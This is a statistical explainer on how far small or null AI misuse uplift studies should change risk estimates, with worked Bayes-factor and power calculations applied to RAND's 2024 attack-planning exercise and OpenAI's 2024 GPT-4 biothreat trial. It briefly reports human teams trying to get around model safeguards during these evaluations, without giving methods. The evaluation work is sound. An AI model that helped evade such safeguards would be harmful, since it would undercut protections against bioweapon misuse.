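# Updating AI misuse risk estimates from small, null or underpowered uplift studies

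## What an uplift study measures and how a null result counts as evidence

An uplift study measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes people's success at a task, compared with other resources such as the internet. This change is called uplift. Researchers give the AI system to some participants, withhold it from the rest, and compare how many in each group succeed. In misuse research, the task relates to some way of causing harm, such as planning an attack, carrying out a laboratory procedure or breaking into a computer network. AI developers and governments want the results to help decide which models are safe to release, and with what safeguards.

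Most uplift studies are small, and several found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, which is called a null result. Anyone estimating the risk of misuse then has to decide whether to lower the estimate a lot, a little, or not at all. The answer depends largely on how likely the study was to detect an effect if one existed, and it takes only a few lines of arithmetic to work out.

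Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. Measuring uplift in the sense defined above requires comparing people who have the system with people who don't.

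### Two groups and one difference

The control group works without AI but normally has internet access, because someone intent on harm already has search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. Comparing AI users with people who had none of these would credit the AI system with everything a search engine could have supplied. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines harmful uplift as the margin over what conventional tools already make possible. It also recommends running the AI system alone on the same task, to find out whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on its output.

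Researchers assign participants to the AI group or the control group at random. If volunteers chose for themselves, the more motivated or technically able might choose the AI group, and their success would look like an effect of the AI. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in anything other than AI access, and statistical methods can account for chance differences. Even so, control participants may secretly use a chatbot, which makes uplift look smaller than it is, or a developer may update the model partway through the study. Even a trial without these problems supports a causal claim only about the kind of people, the task and the model it studied.

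Before the data come in, the researchers choose one outcome, the primary endpoint, as their main test. A study with twenty outcomes and no real effect would still, on average, show one "significant" difference at the usual threshold, so choosing the outcome afterwards would make the test worthless. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory example, Active Site's 2025 trial with 153 novices, in which the primary endpoint was completion of a core sequence of tasks.

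### A small invented trial

Suppose that researchers recruit forty novices and toss coins until twenty have the internet and twenty have the internet plus an AI system. The primary endpoint is finishing a set task within a week. Four of the twenty control participants finish it, and six of the twenty with AI. (The trial is fictitious, and all the figures derived from it are own calculations.)

The control success rate, the share of people without AI access who complete the task, is 4/20 or 20%. The rate with AI is 30%. There are two common ways to compare them:

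- The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it: 30/20 = 1.5. A value of 1 means no uplift.
- The odds ratio is the same comparison made with odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 6/14 with AI and 4/16 without, and their ratio is about 1.71.

The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, but the difference is small when success is rare. With three successes in a hundred against two in a hundred, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 1.52. Readers who mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio will overstate uplift on easy tasks but make little error on hard ones.

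Risk ratios are also unreliable when success is rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds and someone in the assisted group does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating an infinite ratio as a sign of a wholly new capability, which makes sense when the true unaided success rate is zero. But in a pilot with ten people per group, one lucky success against none also gives an infinite ratio, and that is very weak evidence.

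The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of 1.5 runs from about 0.5 to 4.5, which is roughly the range of risk ratios compatible with the data. The AI system may have halved the novices' chances, more than quadrupled them, or had an effect anywhere in between, and forty people are too few to narrow that range.

### Significance and power

The standard test assumes that the AI system makes no difference, so the ten people who finished would have finished in either group, and chance alone put six of them in the AI group. If ten successes are distributed at random among forty people, a given group of twenty gets six or more of them about 36% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.36, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no uplift. (The test is Fisher's exact test, one-sided because only a gain counts as uplift.) Researchers call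 a result significant if the p-value falls below a significance level fixed beforehand, usually 5%. The invented trial's p-value is above that level, so its result is null.

A p-value is calculated by assuming there is no uplift, so a p-value of 0.36 does not mean a 36% chance that there is no uplift. Nor does a high p-value count as evidence for no effect. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) reprints a simulation that repeats the same experiment with the same real effect each time. One run gave a p-value of 0.028 and the next gave 0.817.

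The p-value doesn't measure power, which is the probability that a study gives a significant result if uplift of a stated size exists. If AI access doubled the success rate in the invented trial, from 20% to 40%, a trial with twenty people per group would give a significant result only 29% of the time. If it tripled the rate to 60%, power would be 75%. A trial of this design would therefore miss a doubling about seven times in ten and even a tripling one time in four. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. It is very low when hardly anybody in either group succeeds, because there are then too few successes to compare.

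In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling non-significant clinical trials "negative". One of their examples compared two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The doctors who ran the trial had reported needing 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100 and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. With 100 patients, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they were looking for was real, and its confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Another example was a set of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after a heart attack. Only five reached significance, but together the 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths, which doctors recognised years later than they could have.

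In both cases the treatment being tested was meant to help. When a study tests for danger, missing an effect leaves people exposed, and Altman and Bland doubted that an absence of evidence could justify doing nothing about a threat to public health. Vaccaro and colleagues draw the same conclusion for AI. They argue that missing dangerous uplift does more harm than a false alarm, so researchers should plan for at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift of concern, meaning the smallest that would change a decision about safeguards or release. They give a fivefold gain as an example, but that threshold may not suit every task. In the invented trial, a fivefold gain would mean that everyone with AI succeeds, and forty novices are enough to rule that out.

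### From "not significant" to a probability

So a null result from a weak study should move an estimate less than one from a strong study. How much less follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The probability held before the evidence is the prior, and the probability held after it is the posterior. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

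posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Here the first hypothesis is that the AI system gives uplift of the stated size, and the second is that it gives none. A factor above 1 raises the odds of uplift, a factor below 1 lowers them, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged. Dienes adopts the statistician Harold Jeffreys's convention that a factor between 1/3 and 3 is weak evidence.

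Now consider someone who has heard only that a trial was "not significant", with no numbers attached. This is the normal position of a person who reads headlines or abstracts. Abadie (2018), in *On Statistical Non-Significance*, analyses exactly this reader. The datum is one word, and its probability under each hypothesis follows from the definitions:

- If uplift of the stated size exists, the trial is significant with probability equal to its power. It is non-significant with probability 1 − power.
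- If there is no uplift, the trial is significant, falsely, with probability equal to the significance level. It is non-significant with probability 1 − significance level.

Dividing one by the other gives

Bayes factor for "not significant" = (1 − power) / (1 − significance level)

Start from a prior of 50% that the stated uplift exists, and use the 5% level. With 90% power the factor is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. Prior odds of 1 become posterior odds of 0.11, which is a probability of about 10%. With 36% power the factor is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, and the posterior is about 40%. (Both power figures occur in the Active Site trial. Its researchers planned for 90% power against a large uplift, and afterwards put the power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2.)

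The same calculation can be done in whole numbers with 200 hypothetical trials, 100 of systems that give the stated uplift and 100 of systems that give none. At 90% power, 10 trials in the first group and 95 in the second would produce null results, so 10 of the 105 null results would come from systems with real uplift. At 36% power, the counts would be 64 and 95, so 64 of the 159 null results would come from systems with real uplift.

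Other values of power and other priors give the following posteriors (own calculation, 5% level):

| Power for the stated uplift | Bayes factor | Posterior from a 10% prior | Posterior from a 50% prior | Posterior from an 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 36% | 0.67 | 7% | 40% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 6% | 34% | 68% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 2% | 17% | 46% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
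| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 5% | 17% |

The top row is the trial of bleeding veins. When power equals the significance level, a non-significant result is equally probable whether or not the effect exists, so it should change nobody's mind. In the lower rows, a null result quickly becomes stronger evidence as power rises, but the prior still matters. Someone who thought the effect was 80% likely to exist would still think it 30% likely after a null result from a trial with 90% power.

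A significant result multiplies the odds of uplift by the study's power divided by its significance level. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) recommends that researchers report this ratio when they plan an experiment. At 36% power and a 5% significance level, a positive result would multiply the odds by 7.2, while a null result would cut them by only a third. This is compatible with Abadie's conclusion that non-significant results are often more informative than significant ones, because he has in mind large data sets, where power is close to 100% for nearly any effect and a null result is surprising. Uplift studies with a few dozen people have much less power.

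The formula compares one stated size of uplift with no uplift, so the claim that a study lowers the probability of uplift is incomplete unless the size is stated. In the invented trial, the null result multiplies the odds of a doubling against no uplift by about 0.75, and the odds of a tripling by about 0.26. A reader who started at 50% in each case would end at about 43% for the doubling and 21% for the tripling. A reader whose prior covers many sizes has to average the power across them.

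### What the full data add

The label "not significant" covers every outcome short of the threshold. In the invented trial, six successes with AI against four without would be a null result, and so would two against four, although the first result points toward uplift and the second points away from it.

Suppose everyone agrees that the control success rate is 20%. The control group's result is then equally probable under both hypotheses and cancels out, which leaves the twenty people with AI. Six of them succeeded, and the Bayes factor comparing a true rate of 40% (a doubling) with 20% (no uplift) is (0.4/0.2)^6 × (0.6/0.8)^14, or about 1.1. The verdict alone gave 0.75, which is mild evidence against a doubling, but the actual counts are no evidence against it. If two people had succeeded instead of six, the factor would have been about 0.02, which is strong evidence against a doubling.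 For a tripling, the factor from six successes is about 0.04, compared with 0.26 from the verdict alone. In a real analysis the control rate is also uncertain, and these factors would shift with the prior on it.

Reporting only that a result is significant loses information in the same way. Bayarri and colleagues analyse an HIV vaccine trial with 45% power, where the word "significant" alone counts as 9 to 1 evidence for the vaccine. The actual data favour it by about 4 to 1 under a prior based on the study team's own planning, and by less than 9 to 1 under any prior. The verdict alone is a fallback for readers who have nothing better, but they often need very little more. Abadie shows that when estimates are normally distributed, the p-value and the direction of the difference are enough to recover all the information the full data contain about the effect.

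With the full data, an analyst can also compute a posterior for every possible size of uplift instead of comparing only two hypotheses. The usual summary is a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability. If every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, six successes in twenty give a 95% credible interval of about 15% to 52% for the true rate with AI. That range includes both 20%, which would mean no uplift, and 40%, which would mean a doubling. People often misread confidence intervals as credible intervals. The two can be numerically close, but only a credible interval depends on a prior, and only it justifies saying there is "a 95% probability that the true value lies here".

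Intervals also distinguish two kinds of null result that look the same in a table of p-values. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026), a paper on research in finance, calls them bounded and vacuous. A null result is bounded if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter, and vacuous if the interval is so wide that it excludes almost nothing. For misuse risk, a study is reassuring if the upper end of its interval lies below the smallest uplift of concern, whether or not the difference was significant.

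### Power after the fact

Researchers who get a null result often compute their study's power afterward. Whether this helps depends on the effect size they assume.

Many people calculate a study's power using the effect they have just observed. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this "observed power" is the p-value in another form. In a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of 50%, and any less significant result corresponds to lower power. The invented trial's p-value of 0.36 converts to roughly 10%, as would a p-value of 0.36 from a trial with ten thousand participants. Practically every null result therefore has low observed power, so citing it doesn't explain why a result was not significant. Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, gives two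 estimates that both have a p-value of 0.71 and observed power of 7%. One is a hazard ratio (a relative rate of harm) of 0.86, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91. The other is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. Doctors could learn almost nothing from the first study, whereas the second almost settled the question.

Power calculated for an effect size chosen on other grounds differs from observed power because it does not depend on the observed difference. The formula for a bare verdict requires this kind of power. Dienes insists that the effect size should be the smallest effect of interest, since power for a large effect does not measure the chance of missing a modest one. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) warns against extending the criticism of observed power to every power calculation done after the data are in.

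Hoenig and Heisey are stricter and also reject using power at a chosen effect size to interpret data already collected. In their example, an experiment yields an estimate of 2 with a standard error (its typical random error) of 1.0255, just short of significance on a two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01 and so includes 4, even though a null result from an experiment with 97.4% power to detect a true value of 4 would seem to rule it out.

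The Bayes factor for an effect of 4 against an effect of 0 depends on whether the reader has only the verdict or also the estimate (own calculation). A non-significant verdict has probability 0.026 if the effect is 4 and 0.95 if it is 0, which gives a factor of about 0.03. That would lower a reader's probability for an effect of 4 from 50% to 3%. The estimate of 2 is halfway between 0 and 4 and equally probable under either, so its factor is 1. The verdict's 0.03 averages over all non-significant outcomes, most of which would have fallen well below 2 and counted heavily against 4, unlike this one. Wagenmakers, Verhagen and colleagues (2015) point out in *A power fallacy* that high power makes informative data likely but does not guarantee them, and that a weak experiment sometimes produces an informative result. Hoenig and Heisey's argument holds for a reader who has the estimate and its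 interval. For a reader with only the verdict, power at a stated effect is the best guide available, and it also helps in judging whether a design was ever likely to answer its question.

### Task, attacker and year

Everything so far concerns success at a task. An estimate of misuse risk also involves two other quantities, which writers on the subject easily confuse.

An uplift study measures uplift on a task. An attacker's chance of success is the probability that one real attempt, by someone with real motives and resources, ends in harm. It depends on the whole attack chain, the sequence of stages that must all succeed for an attack to cause harm. A study usually covers one of these stages or a safe stand-in for it. The yearly risk of harm also depends on how many people try.

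Some invented numbers show how the three connect. Suppose an attack requires the task from the forty-person trial, at which people without AI succeed 20% of the time, and an attacker who succeeds at it has a 1% chance of completing everything else. Each attempt then has a 0.2% chance of success. With two attempts a year, the yearly risk is about 0.4%, or about 0.8% if AI access doubles success at the task and changes nothing else. Someone who gives the doubling a 50% chance should put the yearly risk at 0.6%. A null result from a study with 36% power lowers that to about 0.56%, and one from a study with 90% power lowers it to about 0.44%. No null result on this task can lower the estimate below 0.4%, the risk without AI. The trial does not measure the 1% chance or the number of attempts, which matter just as much to the total, and AI could change either of them even if uplift on the measured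 task were zero.

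## RAND's 2024 attack-planning exercise with fifteen teams

In January 2024 RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an uplift study of the planning stage of a biological attack. It tested whether large language models helped teams of researchers write a workable attack plan. Teams with a model scored slightly lower on average than teams without one, and the difference was not significant. The report concluded that attack planning was beyond the capability of the models of the time.

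### Design

Researchers from RAND and the firm Gryphon Scientific played the attackers in teams of three. Each of the four scenarios had a different kind of attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction or a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name these two models, which were from summer 2023. Teams were randomly assigned a scenario and a kind of access. Each of these twelve teams had seven weeks to write its plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

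Four experts scored the plans for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 meant "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory". The experts scored the plans separately, met for two days to debate them, and then gave final scores. Because an attack needs both kinds of feasibility, RAND combined them into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. One team scored 4.50 on operations and 1.25 on biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

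Three extra teams, all with access to a language model, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The other team was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, and RAND added it after seeing the main teams struggle to get useful answers.

### Results

These are the viability scores of the twelve main teams. (The standard deviations, which measure the spread between teams, are own calculations.)

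| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Standard deviation | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.65 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the four internet-only teams (p = 0.64). LLM A's teams averaged 0.12 points above the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and LLM B's averaged 0.56 below (p = 0.25). The largest difference in favour of a model was in operational feasibility, where LLM A's teams led by 0.88 points (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues said this could be due to chance, since it was the only one of four such comparisons that favoured a model. With four teams on each side, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about −0.5 to 2.3 (own calculation), so it could reflect either chance or a large benefit.

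With so few teams, one team's score can determine which group comes out ahead. If a single internet-only team had scored one point lower, that group's average would have fallen by 0.25 and the teams with a model would have had the higher average. Mouton and colleagues suspected that the internet-only team in scenario 4 had underperformed. That team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise.

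### Why the sample size is twelve

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, lists the exercise with a sample size of 45, the number of people in all fifteen teams. It describes OpenAI's trial of the same month, which had 100 participants, as more than twice as large. But OpenAI's participants worked alone, while RAND's worked in threes and produced one plan per team. RAND's main comparison used 12 of the teams, so its sample size is 12.

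*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers can independently assign to a treatment, and the sample size as the number of those units. RAND assigned teams, so each team is one unit. The three members of a team share a plan, a model and each other's mistakes, so the second and third members add no independent information about the model's effect.

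Having more judges doesn't increase the sample size either. It makes the score for a given plan more accurate, but it can't show how a different team with the same model would have done. RAND's judges also discussed the plans before giving their final scores, so their ratings were not independent.

Counting the wrong unit makes a study look much more precise than it is. With the team as the unit, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model runs from −1.25 to 0.80 points. If an analyst entered every team's score three times, once per member, it would shrink to between −0.72 and 0.28. Entering it eight times, once per judge, would give −0.52 to 0.07, which seems to exclude nearly any benefit from AI. (All three intervals are own calculations from the published scores. The first comes from a test that reproduces RAND's p-value of 0.64.)

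RAND's p-values treat the team as the unit, so the mistake, which is a common one, is in how others have described the study. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments in which researchers treated the parent animals and measured the offspring, and found that 46% had inflated their sample size by counting each offspring as a separate unit.

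### What the exercise could have detected

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 in the viability score. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant (1.03 by this report's calculation). If the models had truly added 1.0 points, the observed difference would have fallen below 1.0 about as often as above it, so the exercise had only about 50% power to detect that gain. The true gain had to be about 1.4 points for 80% power, and about 1.8 for the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. A gain of 1.8 would have lifted the average internet-only plan above the best of all fifteen.

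The report also says that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger, but even that looks too small. With 120 teams and the same spread, a difference of 0.22 would have a p-value of about 0.13. The study would need about 400 teams, or 1,200 people, for an 80% chance of a significant result.

How far should the result move someone's estimate? The table below starts from a 50% prior that the models give the stated gain and 50% that they give none. (Own calculation. Power is for both models together in a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the last two columns use a t-distribution around the observed difference.)

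| True gain in viability score | Power | Posterior from "not significant" alone | Posterior from the scores, both models | Posterior from the scores, LLM A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 47% | 25% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 34% | 6% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 97% | 3% | under 1% | 7% |

The scores count for much more than the verdict, because the teams with a model did worse and not merely insignificantly better. Someone who had thought a one-point gain as likely as no gain should have largely dropped the idea for the two models taken together. But an attacker would use whichever model worked better, and for LLM A alone the evidence against a one-point gain is weak. (Picking the better model after seeing the scores flatters it somewhat, so the truth probably lies between the last two columns.)

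### Equivalence testing

Statisticians use a separate procedure, called equivalence testing, to support a claim that AI makes no meaningful difference. Before collecting data, researchers set a margin, the largest difference they would regard as too small to matter. They may claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin in both directions. A test at the 5% level conventionally uses a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end.

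An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. A small, noisy study, which tends to produce a reassuring null result in an ordinary test, tends to fail an equivalence test because its confidence interval is too wide to fit inside any reasonable margin. For misuse risk, only the upper end of the interval matters.

RAND set no margin, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides one that can be borrowed. In this Amazon-led study, 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Uplift counted as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of a scale's range, which is 0.8 points on RAND's scale.

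The 90% interval for RAND's two models together runs from −1.06 to 0.61 (own calculation). Equivalence fails because the lower end is outside the 0.8-point margin, but the upper end is inside it, so the data exclude an average gain of 0.8 points. They would not exclude a gain of 0.5, so anyone who sets the margin after seeing the 0.61 can choose 0.5 or 0.8 to get the answer they want. For LLM A alone, the upper end is about 1.6, and the test fails under either margin. The borrowed margin also has no particular connection to danger on RAND's scale, because nobody has established how an extra 0.8 points would change the chance of a real attack.

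Gupta and colleagues used their 10% rule only to declare uplift, so their finding of no material uplift in biology does not show that any improvement was smaller than 10%.

### From the scores to the conclusion

RAND's narrowest finding is that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly. In the abstract, RAND makes the broader claim that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND had overstated its results by drawing conclusions about attacks from an exercise about plans. He also noted that the same differences could have been significant with more participants.

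The report itself contains most of the material for this criticism. It says that the lack of significance may be due to the small sample, that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model, and that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The extra teams illustrate how much teams differed. In scenario 3, the five teams with a model scored from 1.25 to 5.24. The two inexperienced teams got 2.12 and 1.25, while the team skilled at circumventing safeguards got 5.24, the best score of all fifteen. However, only four experts judged that team's plan, and it did not go through the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

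None of the extra teams had an internet-only counterpart, so their scores can't measure uplift. The inexperienced teams did badly with a model, but they might have done worse without one. The missing comparison matters because AI might help novices most, and each of the twelve main teams was supposed to include someone with experience in biology.

RAND left the safeguards on, which further weakens the claim that planning lay beyond the models' *capability*. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web, but a refusal is little evidence of what a model could do if it answered. Under *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* (Lizka, 2024), one commenter noted that the result may not apply to models whose weights anyone can download, since users can train the safeguards away. Another replied that removing them might have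 changed little. The team that knew how to get past the safeguards wrote the best plan, but RAND, after reading its chat logs, attributed this to the team's study of the academic literature and not to the model. That is some evidence for the reply, though it comes from a single team.

### Low scores and small differences

No plan was satisfactory, either from the teams with AI or from those without it. This finding about the plans' absolute quality is separate from the comparison between the teams, and in some ways it is better evidence.

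The difference between groups estimates what AI adds, and the scores themselves show how close the teams came to a plan that might work. A small difference is compatible with any level of danger. If every team had scored 8, the difference would also have been zero, but we would have concluded that the internet alone was enough to plan an attack. A model could also raise scores from 2 to 4, a large and significant uplift, and still leave every plan unworkable.

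Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, well below the 7 needed for a satisfactory plan. Even if the model's true benefit were 0.80 points, the top of the 95% interval, the average internet-only plan would have risen only to about 4.3, which is still "problematic". The number of satisfactory plans is weaker evidence than the scores. None of the eight main teams with a model wrote one, but that would happen about 5% of the time if 31% of such teams could (own calculation). The low average is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attack needs only one good team.

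Mouton and colleagues offer three explanations for the low scores. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate attackers, the design of the exercise may have hindered them, or planning a biological attack may simply be very hard. Only the last is reassuring about real attackers. They support it with a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which 36 attacks used a biological weapon and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. They also expected carrying out a plan to be harder than writing one, though the exercise did not test this.

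Developers still conflate the two kinds of evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial in which ten novices used a model called Beam and ten used another, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report acknowledges the small sample and an outlier, then concludes that neither model offers material uplift. The zeros show that most of these novices failed at the task even with an AI model. But the trial compared one AI model with another, so it could not measure how much either helps beyond internet access alone.

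RAND's low scores reflect the models of summer 2023. Mouton and colleagues did not estimate how far attack planning lay beyond those models, and they left open whether the next generation would close the gap. At the end of 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from conversations with three models from 2024 that these could already guide a motivated user through demanding laboratory work. The essay had no comparison group, so its evidence concerns what the models can explain, not how much better people do with them. It doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which was about older models and a different stage of an attack.

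## OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 with one hundred participants

In the same month that RAND reported its null result, OpenAI published an uplift study with more participants, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It found that people with access to GPT-4 wrote somewhat better answers to questions about creating biological threats than people who had only the internet. OpenAI counted none of the differences as statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons it made, but without that correction one of the main results would have been significant.

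### Design and results

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each cohort to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five written tasks in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Each task covered one stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Participants didn't carry out any of these stages, so the trial measured access to information rather than practical ability.

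Experts from Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had worked with RAND, graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. They scored each answer from 1 to 10 on both accuracy (whether it included all the key steps) and completeness (whether it included the necessary details). A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for the later ones. As Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing, which probably made the scores noisier.

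The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'.

| Cohort | Version of GPT-4 | Mean gain in accuracy | Mean gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Without refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 |
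| Students | Standard | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The difference between experts and students could come from the refusals just as easily as from AI helping experts more. OpenAI's next trial, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), avoided this problem by randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the standard model or a version without refusals.

OpenAI found no clear differences in the other three outcomes, which were the novelty of the answers, the time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks. It suspected that completeness rose partly because GPT-4 writes long answers, while people searching the web don't write down everything they find. Overall, it concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

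### What the Bonferroni correction did

OpenAI tested every outcome on every task in each cohort. It doesn't state the number of tests, but five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts would make 50. If GPT-4 had no effect on any outcome, 50 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 92% chance of giving at least one significant result.

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/50 = 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false positive among the 50 tests to at most 5%. The outcomes here were surely correlated, which lowers that chance further and makes the correction stricter than necessary.

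In a footnote, OpenAI says that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct, the difference would have been significant. The report gives no p-values, standard deviations or confidence intervals for the mean gains, but the footnote makes it possible to work out some limits. (These are own calculations. They assume that the footnote refers to the experts, because the students' gain of 0.25 could have been significant only if their average scores hardly varied.)

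The experts' gain of 0.88 is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level only if its standard error is below about 0.52, and it misses the corrected level of 0.001 only if the standard error is above about 0.27. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from −0.2 to 1.9 at its widest and from 0.3 to 1.4 at its narrowest.

Every interval includes a true gain of 1.4 points, so "at most a mild uplift" holds for the experts only if 1.4 points on a ten-point scale is mild. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous. The data support "probably some uplift, of uncertain size" better than an upper limit on the uplift.

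### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had misanalysed its data in a way that understated the risk. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction is meant for cases where a researcher runs many unrelated tests with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever result is significant. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that people with the model would be more accurate, and a single test of that hypothesis needs no correction.

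The case for correcting for multiple comparisons is that OpenAI measured dozens of outcomes and named no primary endpoint. Total accuracy is the natural choice, but if completeness had shown the clearer gain, someone could have called that the obvious test instead. In psychology, many findings from small samples tested in many ways without correction later failed to replicate. Marcus called for a larger trial with experts and one test registered in advance, which would address this concern.

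OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to him, but its report already concedes much of his point. It warns that standard methods are designed to minimise false positives, and that in this field missing a real effect may cost far more. (Marcus also complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test. The appendix now on OpenAI's page does name it, a one-sided t-test.)

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with the model than without it, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task, so the five results are not independent.

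Marcus also pointed to the formulation task, where 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. His case is much weaker for this task than for total accuracy. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.17, which isn't significant even without a correction. Given that five experts in all scored at least 8, the data favour a doubling of the odds over no uplift by only 2.2 to 1 (own calculations).

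### One result, two verdicts

A correction changes the threshold for calling a result significant, but it doesn't change anyone's score. The Bayes factor depends only on how probable those scores are under each hypothesis, so the correction doesn't affect it.

Take the experts' gain in accuracy and assume a standard error of 0.42, near the middle of the possible range. The p-value is then about 0.02, which is significant at the 5% level and not significant at 0.001. Suppose someone starts with a 50% prior that GPT-4 adds one point to experts' accuracy and 50% that it adds nothing. If the one-point gain is real, a trial this precise has about 76% power at the uncorrected level and about 20% at the corrected one. (Own calculation, as is the table.)

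| What the reader knows | Bayes factor for a one-point gain | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Only "not significant", after the correction | 0.80 | 44% |
| Only "significant", without the correction | 15 | 94% |
| The gain of 0.88 and its standard error | 8 | 89% |

The two verdicts come from the same fifty people but would lead readers to update in opposite directions. A reader who has the estimated uplift gets a factor of about 8 however many tests OpenAI ran. Many readers have seen only the first verdict. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists the trial under "No statistically significant uplift", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cites it as showing a mild and non-significant uplift at most. Anyone who relied on such a summary should have barely changed their risk estimate, because the corrected test had only about 20% power.

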